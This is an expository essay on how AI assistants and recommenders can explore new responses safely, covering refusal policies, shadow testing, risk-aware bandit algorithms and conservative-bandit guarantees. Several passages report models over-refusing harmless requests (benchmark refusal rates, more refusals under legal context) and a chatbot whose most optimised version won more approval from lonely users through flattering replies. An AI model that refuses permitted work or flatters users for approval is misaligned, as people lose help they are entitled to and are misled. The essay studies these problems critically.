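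A developer could use a much smaller p to avoid weakening the refusal considerably, but would then learn very slowly. To keep the chance of getting any answer in 50 attempts below 1%, p would have to be about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. At that rate, collecting 200 exploratory answers would take about a million requests that the assistant should refuse.

OpenAI applies the same logic when it tests resistance to misuse. In one evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker gets up to n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. OpenAI does vary Astra's boundary from user to user, but it bases this on risk, having trained the model so that the boundary can be more conservative for users flagged as potentially high-risk.

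An eligibility rule can't reduce p to zero, because the baseline's own responses are partly random. Kireyev found that the same model sometimes refused a request in one conversation and answered an identical request in another. If a baseline wrongly answers a request 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one answer in 50 attempts is about 5%. If the developer sends 2% of attempts to an exploratory policy that always answers, that chance rises to about 65%.

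### The harm of wrongful refusals

An assistant could pass this test by refusing every request, but many people who need help would then go without it. A parent whose toddler has just swallowed some tablets may ask how many are dangerous. A woman leaving a violent partner may ask how stalking software works. If the assistant refuses because their questions resemble those of a poisoner or a stalker, they may lose time or turn to a worse source.

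Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question that contains an alarming word.

Tests of over-refusal usually consist of such misleading requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested audio-capable models with spoken requests that sound harmful but aren't. Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Average over-refusal fell for every model when the request came with a written description of the background. The requests were chosen to be difficult, so these figures don't mean that the models refuse nearly half of ordinary requests.

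Extra context can also make a model more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers and found that they refused more when the prompt described criminal-legal work. Invoking legal authority could increase refusals too. A defence lawyer who explains why she needs to discuss a crime may therefore get less help than if she had left out the explanation.

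In real use, the rate depends heavily on the product. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz roughly estimates that 5% of a user's natural queries trigger Fable 5's safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and frontier-model work and go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. He attributes this to Anthropic giving priority to avoiding missed harms. A fallback to another model inconveniences the user less than a refusal, but it comes from the same kind of misjudgment.

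Anthropic's tests show some of the trade-off between the two errors. In June 2026 the company reported that, on cybersecurity cases in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Developers can sometimes reduce both errors. OpenAI reported that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was more helpful on legitimate ones. These are the companies' own evaluations, but OpenAI's at least indicates that it could detect progress at the refusal boundary on a fixed set of test conversations, without randomising refusals for users.

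The opposing argument is that such tests contain only the cases someone thought to include. If an assistant always refuses a certain kind of request, the developer never sees what would happen if it answered. This problem, called deficient support, is worst for the strictest models. Kireyev's method depends on a model sometimes answering and sometimes refusing nearly the same request. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests in his data, often so predictably that he couldn't estimate the effect of its refusals with useful precision.

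For other models, the accidental variation was enough for Kireyev to obtain precise estimates, covering 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A simple comparison would have been badly misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner anyway. For the model Koala-13b, the estimated reduction fell from 21 points to 3 when he adjusted for the content of the request.

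The conversations come from research-oriented platforms and the models are mostly old, so the numbers may not carry over to current products. The numbers also measure whether people kept chatting, not whether the refusal harmed them, so a parent who leaves to ring a poison centre counts as a loss. Still, the method gives developers some live evidence about refusals without requiring them to deliberately answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Kireyev himself describes such deliberate answering as an ethical burden of A/B tests on refusal policy.

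### Exploration among permitted answers

The choice need not be between a full answer and a flat refusal. Safe completions, a training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, reward the most helpful response that stays within safety limits. The idea is to judge what the assistant writes instead of guessing the user's intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

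r = h · s.

Helpfulness includes doing the task, explaining a refusal well, and offering constructive alternatives. Suppose a user asks for something that would be dangerous to explain in full detail. Complete instructions might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a general overview with a safer alternative might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for 0.6. Models do the scoring, so an annoyed user can't lower the reward for a correct refusal.

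To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with safe completions and one with conventional refusals. Human reviewers compared their responses to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%. In automatic grading, however, the safe-completion model scored slightly lower on safety for malicious requests for illicit help.

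If every candidate response is safe for third parties, an assistant could explore among them, for example by testing whether a refused user prefers a one-line refusal, a reason or a suggestion of where else to look. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly separates whether to refuse from how to refuse, by preserving the refusal boundary while making the response more explanatory and constructive.

There is probably a lot to gain from exploring how an assistant refuses. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers, but when refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Zheng and colleagues found that giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusal.

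It is hard to make sure that the candidates are safe. Human reviewers still rated about one in ten of the safe-completion model's responses as unsafe or borderline unsafe. The reward formula doesn't set a hard limit on safety either. In the example above, a more detailed answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 would score 0.72 and beat the perfectly safe overview. If users' ratings decide which candidate wins, the more detailed one will usually win, which pushes the assistant towards the edge of what is allowed. Several partial answers may also reveal more together than any one of them does alone.

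Exploration therefore seems acceptable when it varies the tone, explanation and alternatives offered, and a separate check rejects unsafe candidates before anyone sees them. It should not vary how much dangerous detail the answer contains. If the person asking may be in crisis, even the wording of a refusal carries high stakes, so the exclusion for crisis conversations should apply.

### Silent testing

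A developer can also test a new refusal rule without affecting any user. In silent testing, which engineers often call shadow testing, the system handles every request under the current rule. It also runs the candidate rule on a copy of the request and records the result without acting on it. People then review the cases where the two results differ.

Suppose a candidate refusal rule disagrees with the current one on 5,000 of a million requests. It would answer 3,000 that the current rule refuses, and refuse 2,000 that the current rule answers. Reviewers read a random 500 from each group and judge that answering would be fine in 450 of the first sample and 350 of the second. At those rates, the candidate would remove 2,700 wrongful refusals and add 1,400, and it would allow 300 harmful answers and prevent 600. The candidate looks better on both counts, and the comparison didn't require giving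 any user an untried response.

Yuan and colleagues similarly ran their models on about 9,000 recorded, anonymised ChatGPT prompts and graded the responses without sending them to the original users. OpenAI also built some of Astra's tests around difficult production cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally.

Human reviewers are important here because a model reviewing the disagreements might approve a rule that makes the assistant refuse too often. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that model graders rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users do. Users may favour too few refusals, so reviewers need to consider harm to third parties as well as what the requester wants.

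Even careful reviewers will miss some errors. If one of the 3,000 newly answered requests would lead to a catastrophe, a random sample of 500 has a five-in-six chance of missing it. Reviewers should read every request on the most dangerous topics. They also need to check some cases where the rules agree, since both rules may wrongly refuse the same question, such as one about stalking software.

Silent testing can't show how users would have reacted to the candidate's responses, because the log contains only their replies to the responses they actually received. If the candidate would have asked a clarifying question, nobody knows how the user would have answered. A reward model can fill part of this gap. Han and colleagues scored ten successive models on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in heart reactions in live tests. But those scores predict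 how often a whole model earns hearts, not whether a parent who got a refusal rang a poison centre, tried another chatbot or gave up.

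## How can an algorithm explore less when a situation is risky?

The best-developed algorithms for reducing exploration in risky situations predate chatbots. Between 2012 and 2014, the computer scientist Djallel Bouneffouf, then at Télécom SudParis, and his colleagues designed recommender systems that suggested company documents to business users on their phones. The systems explored a lot when a user was on holiday, because a dull suggestion hardly matters then. They explored little or not at all when a salesperson was at lunch with a client, because a dull suggestion would waste time at a bad moment.

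### No exploration in critical situations

Epsilon-greedy, the simplest exploration algorithm, picks an option at random with probability e and otherwise picks the option with the best average so far. *Recommandation mobile, sensible au contexte de contenus évolutifs* (Bouneffouf, 2014) describes contextual epsilon-greedy, a variant that Bouneffouf and his colleagues introduced in 2012, in which e depends on the user's situation. A situation consists of a place, a time and the people present, such as (restaurant, midday, client). Experts list the critical situations in advance. Here the experts were the sales staff, who named lunch with a client and a morning meeting with their manager.

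The algorithm then measures how similar the current situation is to the nearest critical one, using a tree of concepts for places, another for times and a third for people. The similarity of two concepts is twice the depth of their closest common ancestor, divided by the sum of their own depths. Suppose "office" and "meeting room" both sit under "workplace", which sits under the root "place". Counting the root as depth 1, the similarity is 2 · 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. Identical concepts score 1, so the total for place, time and people can reach 3. The exploration rate is

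e = 1 − sim/B if sim < B, and e = 0 otherwise.

Bouneffouf set the threshold B at 2.4, the value at which the automatic grouping of situations best matched a manual one. A similarity of 1.8 gives an exploration rate of 25%, and one of 2.4 or more gives a rate of zero.

This rule combines a strict exclusion with a graded exploration rate, but two of its features would cause trouble in a chatbot. When the similarity is 0, the rate is 100%, so a user whose situation resembles no critical one gets only random picks. The algorithm also adds every situation it classifies as critical to the set it compares later situations with. If that set includes lunch with a client, the algorithm could add lunch with a colleague, and then lunch with a friend because it resembles lunch with a colleague. The algorithm has no step for removing situations, so the range of situations excluded from exploration can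 only grow.

Bouneffouf tested the rule on 10,000 situations sampled from the 178,369 in 18 months of logs. The rule's click rate ended up about twice that of pure exploitation, which always shows the documents with the best record, but pure exploitation improved faster during the first 2,000 rounds.

### R-UCB step by step

Contextual epsilon-greedy measures only resemblance to a list. Bouneffouf, Bouzeghoub and Gancarski (2013), in *Risk-aware recommender systems*, proposed an algorithm that takes the risk level of the situation into account. Bouneffouf (2014), in *R-UCB*, gives a detailed version, which computes a risk score R between 0 and 1. For each list of recommendations, the algorithm does the following:

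1. It finds the past situation most similar to the present one and retrieves the documents recommended there, with their click rates.
2. It computes R for the present situation.
3. It sets the exploration rate to e = e_max − R · (e_max − e_min).
4. For each place in the list, it picks a random document with probability e, and otherwise the document with the highest upper confidence bound.

Bouneffouf set e_max to 0.5 and e_min to 0.1, so the exploration rate e falls from 50% when R is 0 to 10% when R is 1. When R is 0.75, e = 0.5 − 0.75 · 0.4 = 0.2. If e_min were zero, the formula would be the simple graded rule e₀ · (1 − s(x)).

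The upper confidence bound is a document's click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty:

b = r + √(2 ln t / n)

where r is the click rate, n is how often the system has recommended the document, and t is the number of rounds so far. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds one document has a 50% click rate from 400 recommendations and another has a 20% click rate from 20. The bounds are 0.50 + 0.19 = 0.69 and 0.20 + 0.83 = 1.03, so the system recommends the second document, although it currently looks worse.

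The bonus also causes exploration, and the risk score doesn't affect it, because R controls only the random picks. A developer who copied R-UCB and set e_min to zero would still be experimenting in critical situations unless they also removed the bonus there and chose by the plain average.

### The three parts of the risk score

R combines three scores. One comes from concepts such as "client" or "holiday", each labelled with a risk level between 0 and 1. The algorithm takes a weighted combination of the levels for the place, the time and the people.

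Another method compares the present situation with the most typical of the known critical situations, this time averaging the three similarities so that the maximum is 1. If this average, sim, is below a threshold B, the score is 1 − B + sim. Otherwise, the score is 1. Bouneffouf set B at 0.7, so a similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 0.8, and even a similarity of 0 gives 0.3.

The remaining score comes from low click rates. The algorithm computes a threshold v, which is the average click rate across situations minus two standard deviations. A situation at or below v gets a score of 1, and one above it gets

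1 − (click rate − v) / (1 − v).

If the average is 40% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, v is 0.2. A situation with a click rate of 48% then scores 1 − 0.28/0.8 = 0.65.

If the label score is also 0.8 and all three scores have equal weight, R is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.65)/3 = 0.75, which gives the 20% exploration rate above. Bouneffouf chose the real weights by testing them offline.

Averaging the scores is a poor choice when one warning should be enough to limit exploration. Suppose a chatbot user mentions an overdose in an unusual way. The label score might be 1, the similarity to known crises 0.3 and the click-rate score 0.2. Their average, R, is 0.5, so the exploration rate is 30%. If the algorithm used the highest of the three scores instead, R would be 1 and the rate would fall to its minimum.

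### What the studies measured

"Risk" in these systems meant the chance of annoying a busy person, not a danger to anyone's health or freedom. In *Context-Based Information Retrieval in Risky Environment*, Bouneffouf (2014) applies the same three-part score to a search engine and defines risk as "the possibility to disturb or to upset the user".

The data for R-UCB came from 356,738 situations recorded during a two-month diary study with a software company. Bouneffouf counted 43% of them as risky. Situations with risk scores above 80% mostly involved people in their offices, and those with scores between 60% and 80% mostly involved business lunches. The algorithm assigned these scores itself, so the 43% doesn't measure how often a bad recommendation caused trouble.

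He chose the similarity threshold by comparing the automatic grouping of a sample of 891 situations with his own manual grouping. The best threshold reached an accuracy of 0.769. He noted that treating a harmless situation as critical is tolerable, while treating a critical one as harmless can do damage. But he chose the threshold by overall accuracy, which counts both mistakes equally.

In offline tests, R-UCB achieved about twice the click rate of pure exploitation. VDBE-UCB, which explores more where its estimates are still changing, achieved about 1.5 times the baseline rate. R-UCB's lead over the other algorithms was larger in riskier situations.

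Bouneffouf then ran an online test with 3,000 professional users, randomly divided into three groups. During a first week without recommendations, each group opened an average of 16 to 17 documents that were new to them. In the second week, the average rose to 29 with R-UCB, 23.2 with VDBE-UCB and 22.1 with a third algorithm. All three groups received recommendations that week, so the comparison between groups is more informative than the rise.

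The search-engine study had 3,500 users and lasted 28 days. Users clicked on 0.82 top-ten results per request with the full risk score, 0.74 when the score used only similarity, and 0.52 without exploration. These are good results for a document recommender, but nobody measured how many meetings the recommendations disturbed, so they don't show that the risk score reduced even the mild harm it was designed to prevent.

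### The argument for a minimum of exploration

R-UCB makes at least 10% of its picks at random, even in the most critical situations. Bouneffouf argued that its choices there would otherwise stay poor. He tested the underlying algorithm on half of the critical situations, using different fixed exploration rates. Below 10% it failed to find interesting documents, and above 50% it lost too many clicks. He set both limits by counting clicks, so a disturbed user counted only as a missing click.

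His work is not entirely consistent on this point. The search-engine paper also has an e_min, but it states that during a professional meeting the system must only exploit. Its printed formula is e = e_max − R · (1 − e_min). With R-UCB's values, e becomes negative once R exceeds about 0.56, so the system does not explore.

The argument for a minimum amount of exploration is sound for company documents, because new ones keep arriving and a system that only repeats past successes won't recommend them. A salesperson who gets a dull document today will probably get a better one next week. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) gives a more serious example in predictive policing. The police observe crime only where they send officers, and critics have blamed the unfairness of such systems on a lack of exploration.

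It may seem that the argument must fail for medical or crisis conversations simply because more is at stake. But higher stakes also make learning more valuable. Suppose a developer tries a new response on m people and then gives the better response to N later users. Let h be the average extra harm per trial, p the probability that the new response is better, and g the average gain for each later user if it is. On a simple count of harms and benefits, the trial is worthwhile if

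m · h < N · p · g.

Suppose 200 trials each lose one minute (h), with a 10% chance of finding an improvement that saves each of 100,000 later users 0.1 minutes (g). The trials lose 200 minutes in total, and the expected gain is 1,000 minutes. If h and g were both 10,000 times larger because health was at stake, the trials would still be worthwhile.

The argument fails if the system can't tell which response was better, because the right-hand side assumes that later users get the better one. In the blood-clot example, the ratings favoured the more dangerous answer, so later users would have received that one. Crisis conversations have a similar problem because the log looks the same whether a user who stops writing has called a friend or died.

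The simple count also leaves out whether a harm can be repaired. Liaw and Plaut point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all theory on sequential decisions assumes errors are recoverable, for example by limiting how bad a reward can be. R-UCB makes this assumption, since its worst possible outcome is no click. In Liaw and Plaut's model, losses can be arbitrarily large and the system may decline to act. They prove that their algorithm, which explores cautiously, learns well under certain conditions.

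A fixed minimum rate of exploration is also wasteful, because it never ends and includes options already known to be bad. If 20 documents are available, a 10% minimum produces 10,000 random picks over 100,000 picks in critical situations, or about 500 for each document, including the worst. If reviewers first removed the clearly bad responses, a trial with a fixed number of participants would provide most of the same knowledge while exposing far fewer people to random picks.

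Bouneffouf's premise that choices stay poor without exploration isn't always true. Raghavan and colleagues' result for varied users is one exception. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives another, for rewards that are a linear function of the context. In that case, slight random changes to a worst-case problem are enough to make the losses of a greedy algorithm, which never explores, grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

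*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) uses this kind of result in an algorithm called Greedy-First, which starts without exploration and adds it only when there is strong evidence that the greedy approach is failing. This default suits serious situations better than a permanent 10% exploration rate. But it may only postpone the problem, because patients would become part of an experiment once the greedy approach failed. The quality of a reply to a suicidal person is also unlikely to be anything like a linear function of the words in the conversation.

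*CERA-MoA* (2026), which describes a router that learns to distribute questions among several language-model agents, confirms that exploration can be necessary. Removing the router's exploration mechanisms lowered its average score from 63.2 to 57.1 on familiar kinds of task and from 72.8 to 63.9 on unfamiliar ones. But this exploration took place during training, where a badly chosen agent produces a wrong answer but doesn't hurt a user. An assistant may need some exploration without needing to explore on people in crisis.

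### Low clicks as a sign of danger

R-UCB treats a low click rate as evidence of risk. People click less in meetings, but they also click less when the recommendations are bad, and the score can't distinguish the two causes. Suppose the system has only poor documents for people at home in the evening. Few of these people click, so the click-rate score rises towards 1 and exploration falls. The system is then slower to find better documents for the situation where it most needs them. With equal weights, moving that score from 0 to 1 lowers the exploration rate by about 13 percentage points. The 10% minimum exploration rate partly makes up for this by keeping the algorithm from getting stuck.

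The mistake can also spread because, after each recommendation, R-UCB updates the risk level of every concept involved to its average across past situations. A run of bad documents can therefore raise the risk level of "home", which lowers exploration in other situations at home.

The confusion makes one of the study's findings hard to interpret. Bouneffouf reported that users clicked very little in high-risk situations, but a low click rate is part of the definition of high risk, so some of that association comes from the definition itself.

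The opposite error would be more dangerous in a chatbot. A lonely user may give a thumbs-up to every flattering reply and come back each night, so the click-rate score would be low and the algorithm would explore more in these conversations. In Meta's experiment, the most strongly optimised model gained the most hearts in this kind of conversation.

A better score would separate the chance of an error from its consequences. *CASEL* (2026), which describes a safety layer for agents that use tools, gives the example of a search and an irreversible transfer that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. A check based only on uncertainty treats them alike, even though the agent can easily repeat the search.

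The risk score used to limit exploration should depend on the consequences of a bad response, and poor past performance should go into a separate estimate of how much there is to learn. An assistant that had given bad recommendations for an evening at home would then explore more. Bad replies in crisis conversations would also indicate a serious gap in knowledge, but the developer should close that gap without live trials.

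### Language-model routers and prompt selection

Bandit algorithms now choose among language models, reasoning strategies and candidate repairs for faulty code, according to *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026). A router already examines each request before choosing a model, so it would be well placed to adjust its exploration rate to the request's risk.

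Recent routers control exploration in other ways. *AdaptRouter* (2026) mixes the learned policy with uniformly random choices at the same rate for every training question. *OrcaRouter* (2026) learns from response quality, cost and operational penalties. After offline training, an operator can freeze it, so that it only exploits, or let it keep learning from live requests. This choice applies to the whole deployment. Freezing the router only for selected conversations would amount to an eligibility rule.

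*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) deals with companies that run the same open model at different prices and levels of quality. One of the 11 providers in its simulation scored only 56% on a set of school maths problems. A cost-aware bandit largely avoided this provider, partly because it also happened to be expensive. If the provider had been cheap, an optimistic algorithm would have sent it users' requests before discovering the problem. The proposed system therefore tests uncertified providers with separate probes before they serve users. This gives every request the same protection, so the system does not need to recognise risky ones.

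The closest recent work concerns system prompts. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Frozen LLMs*, use a bandit to choose among a fixed set of prompts for a model whose weights don't change. They write that random exploration is unacceptable in high-stakes deployments because it may cause severe safety violations. Their reward is

w · utility + (1 − w) · safety

where w depends on the setting and would be low in a mode for children. Suppose prompt A has a utility of 0.9 and a safety of 0.6, and prompt B has 0.5 and 0.95. At w = 0.9, A wins by 0.87 to 0.55. At w = 0.1, B wins by 0.91 to 0.63.

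The weight changes which prompt counts as best, but it doesn't set how much the algorithm explores. The algorithm still picks prompts by an upper confidence bound, so a prompt with an uncertain score can be chosen even in the children's mode. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk with a warm start, training the system on logged queries with utility and safety scores before it serves anyone. They also let the system apply what it learned from one kind of query to another only if the two are similar in both utility and safety, since "How to make a cake" and "How to make a bomb" have similar wording but differ in safety. On benchmarks, their method increased total reward by about 11% over strong alternatives.

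*MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) adds human oversight to a contextual bandit for high-stakes decisions. This could suit a hospital department, but an assistant with millions of conversations a day would need a very large staff.

No published assistant or router from 2025 or 2026 seems to set its exploration rate by the risk of the request. A developer who wanted to do so could take the cut-off from the 2012 rule and a risk score R that measures only consequences:

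e = e₀ · (1 − R/B) if R < B, and e = 0 otherwise.

With e₀ = 2% and B = 0.5, a recipe request with R = 0.05 would get an exploration rate of 1.8%, a tax question with R = 0.4 would get 0.4%, and a question about chest pain with R = 0.9 would get 0%. But if the user called the pain heartburn and the system therefore scored the question at 0.05, it would also get 1.8%.

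## What can be guaranteed about harm while a system explores?

Lowering the exploration rate makes harmful trials rarer but doesn't limit the total damage they can do. Since about 2016, several research groups have designed algorithms with proven limits of this kind.

Any guarantee about harm while a system explores needs assumptions. Liaw and Plaut describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one of two untried actions has unlimited benefits and the other does unlimited harm. A system can only find out which action is harmful by trying one, so no algorithm can do better than guess. Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that the system already knows one safe action, such as whatever the company does today.

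### A budget for losses

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its website's revenue at any point. Its manager wants to test new versions of the site, but standard bandit algorithms experiment wildly at first. The paper also gives the example of dialogue systems, whose designers may fear that experimenting with poor replies would do more harm than good.

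Their setting has one baseline action with average reward μ, and K alternatives. The system must satisfy

m₁ + m₂ + … + m_t ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ

in every round t, where mᵢ is the average reward of the action it took in round i, and α is the share of the baseline's reward that it may lose.

Rounds spent on the baseline build up a budget for trials. With α = 0.05 and μ = 0.7, the system has to average at least 0.665 per round. Each baseline round earns 0.7, so it adds 0.035 to the budget, which reaches 35 after 1,000 rounds. A trial that earns nothing uses up 0.665, so the system can run 52 of them. If each trial earned 0.6, it could run 538.

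The system doesn't know in advance what a trial will earn. In each round, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative UCB, does the following:

1. It finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. It works out what budget would remain if that action, and every alternative it has already tried, were as bad as the data allow.
3. It takes the action if that budget is zero or more, and otherwise takes the baseline action.

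If the system has never tried an action, it has to assume a reward of 0. In the example, it would need 19 baseline rounds before its first trial.

Wu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this algorithm meets the constraint in every round. The proof assumes that each action's average reward lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change over time. Meeting the constraint adds regret roughly proportional to K/(α · μ), so halving α about doubles the added regret. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

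*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to decisions that depend on context, where rewards are a linear function of known features. Its algorithm tries a new action only if the constraint would hold under the worst reward function consistent with the data. The baseline must earn at least some minimum reward in every round. In a simulation with 100 actions, the algorithm never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, while the same algorithm without the safety check broke it often.

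They also proved that their algorithm falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. That helps a company that wants better adverts, but in an assistant it would mean that the tested baseline eventually stops answering anyone, including people in crisis.

The number of rounds spent on the baseline is limited but can still be large. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that this algorithm often stays on the baseline for a very long time before it explores, and that the constraint is often too strict in practice.

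These proofs cover only average rewards, so bad luck can still push the rewards that users actually receive below the required minimum. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) solves this problem by applying the constraint to the rewards received. The problem is harder when an action changes the situations that follow, as a reply does in a long conversation. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that in this setting no algorithm can be guaranteed never to earn less than the baseline would have.

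### Limits on reward and limits on harm

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, drop the assumption of linearity and allow any model that can learn to predict the cost of an action, such as a neural network. Their algorithm selects each action other than the apparent best with probability

1 / (K + γ · gap)

where K is now the total number of actions, the gap is the difference in predicted cost between that action and the apparent best, and γ grows as the system completes more trials. Before taking the selected action, the algorithm checks that the total cost would stay within (1 + α) times the baseline's, with a margin for prediction errors. Otherwise it takes the baseline action. The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the true expected costs exactly.

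Deb and colleagues use costs instead of rewards, which makes a large difference for safety. Suppose a baseline harms one user in 1,000, or 1,000 over a million conversations. If each harmed user counts as a cost of 1, a limit of 5% extra cost allows 1,050 harmed users. If each unharmed user counts as a reward of 1, the baseline's total reward is 999,000, and a limit of 5% lost reward allows 50,950 harmed users.

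The limit on harm protects people better, but it makes learning much slower. If the limit had to hold even when the first trial harmed someone, the system would need about 20,000 baseline conversations before running that trial.

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) sets an even tighter limit on the expected total loss relative to a baseline, one that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million multiplies a 5% budget by 1,000 but only doubles the logarithm.

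### Average and per-group guarantees

None of these limits determines which users bear the losses. Suppose again that an assistant receives a million requests, of which 50,000 are high-stakes, and that the baseline earns 0.7 on each request. With α = 0.05, the assistant must earn at least 95% of the baseline's 700,000, or 665,000. It can earn exactly that by matching the baseline on the 950,000 low-stakes requests. It could therefore give every high-stakes user a worthless response and still meet the constraint, as long as high-stakes requests never made up more than 5% of those received so far.

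An algorithm could concentrate its exploration on people with unusual and serious questions, even though no developer would intend it. Algorithms that use upper confidence bounds favour actions with little data, and an assistant has less data on rare kinds of request than on common ones.

A separate constraint for each level of stakes would prevent this. For each group g, and in every round, the developer would require

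(reward earned in g so far) ≥ (1 − α_g) · (baseline's reward in g so far).

With α_g = 0.001 for high-stakes requests, at most 50 of the 50,000 users could receive a worthless response, however well the assistant did on recipes. With α_g = 0, baseline rounds would add nothing to the budget, so the assistant could never try an unknown response in that group, and the constraint would work like an eligibility rule.

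Separate constraints for each group don't control who within a group is harmed. If most high-stakes requests are about tax, the 50 worthless responses could still all go to suicidal users. Smaller groups reduce this risk, but each needs its own budget and its own data, so learning slows down. The assistant also has to assign each request to the right group.

### Testing a new policy on logged data

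While conservative bandits decide about one action at a time, the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) of Jagerman and colleagues decides when to replace a whole policy. It trains a new policy on the deployed policy's logs and uses propensity weighting to estimate the new policy's reward from the same logs. SEA deploys the new policy only when the lower confidence bound on its reward is at least as high as the upper confidence bound on the deployed policy's reward.

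Each bound lies this far from the estimate:

√(2V · ln(2/δ) / (t − 1)) + 7M · ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

where t is the number of logged rounds, V is the variance of the weighted rewards, M is the largest value a weighted reward can take, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong.

In the example of the wine-stained jumper, the assistant asked about the label (response B) in 2% of 10,000 conversations, and 80% of those users were satisfied. A policy that always gives B therefore has an estimated reward of 0.80, but with δ = 0.05 its lower bound is 0.59. The deployed policy has an estimated reward of 0.70 and an upper bound of 0.76, so SEA would keep it, although B is better. If users kept responding in the same way, SEA would switch after about 51,000 conversations, including about 1,000 in which the assistant gave B.

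Those 1,000 trials show that SEA still needs exploration. Its baseline must already be partly random, so Jagerman and colleagues had their text-classification baseline make some choices at random. They treat these choices as safe because the baseline made them.

At any given check, the probability that SEA deploys a worse policy is provably at most 2δ. In experiments with δ set to 0.05, which allows a probability of up to 10%, it never did so. But the proof covers each check separately, and an assistant that releases a new version every few hours would go through many checks. To keep the total risk over 100 checks to at most 5%, a developer could lower δ to 0.00025, which would widen the main part of the margin by about 56%.

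The experiments used text classification and search results with simulated clicks. When the clicks were almost random, an ordinary online algorithm fell below the baseline on one of three search datasets, while SEA stayed at the baseline's level. On the other two, the online algorithm improved, but SEA did not because it never deployed a new policy. A variant that compared the two estimates without confidence bounds was also safe in every test and often learned faster. This suggests the bounds were more cautious than these tasks required.

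SEA has the same weakness as a single budget, because it compares averages over all contexts. Suppose a new policy raises the reward on low-stakes requests from 0.70 to 0.75 but lowers it on high-stakes requests to 0.40. If 5% of requests are high-stakes, the new policy's average reward is 0.73, and SEA would deploy the policy once it had enough data. A developer could run the comparison separately on high-stakes requests, but would then need enough logged trials of the new responses on those requests.

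### Bad outcomes within a context

Even a policy that does well on average in every group can occasionally produce a terrible outcome. Farsang, Mineiro and Zhang (2022), in *Conditionally Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits*, designed an algorithm that gives up some average performance to avoid the worst outcomes. They distinguish marginal risk, which is calculated from the losses in all contexts together, from conditional risk, which is calculated for each context separately and then added up. With marginal risk, less risk for one customer can make up for more risk for another. They therefore recommend conditional risk where shifting risk between contexts is unacceptable, for example when each context is a customer.

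They measure the risk of an action by its expectile. This is the number m that minimises the average of

(1 − q) · (v − m)² if v > m, and q · (m − v)² otherwise

where v is the loss, between 0 and 1. When q = 0.5, the two cases have equal weight and m is the ordinary average. When q is smaller, losses above m have more weight, so m rises if an action occasionally does great damage.

Suppose one response always has a loss of 0.1, while another has no loss in 95% of cases and a loss of 1 in the other 5%. An ordinary bandit algorithm learns to choose the risky response because its average loss is lower, at 0.05. At q = 0.2, the steady response still has an expectile of 0.1, but the risky one has an expectile of 0.17, so the risk-averse algorithm learns to choose the steady one.

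Banks often use value at risk instead. At the 90% level, this is the loss that 90% of outcomes don't exceed. For the risky response it is 0, because the bad 5% lie beyond the cut-off.

Farsang and colleagues prefer the expectile for more technical reasons. Value at risk lacks a property called coherence, so combining two options can appear to increase risk when it should spread it. Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases, is coherent, but there is no loss function a model could minimise to learn it directly from one observed outcome at a time. Expectiles are coherent and can be learned this way.

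Their guarantee is that total regret, measured in expectiles, grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the underlying prediction method learns quickly enough. It applies to any sequence of contexts, but the model must be able to represent the true expectiles. The limit on regret also loosens as q gets smaller, so stronger caution requires more data. In experiments on pricing, inventory and software tuning, reducing the worst outcomes lowered average performance relatively little.

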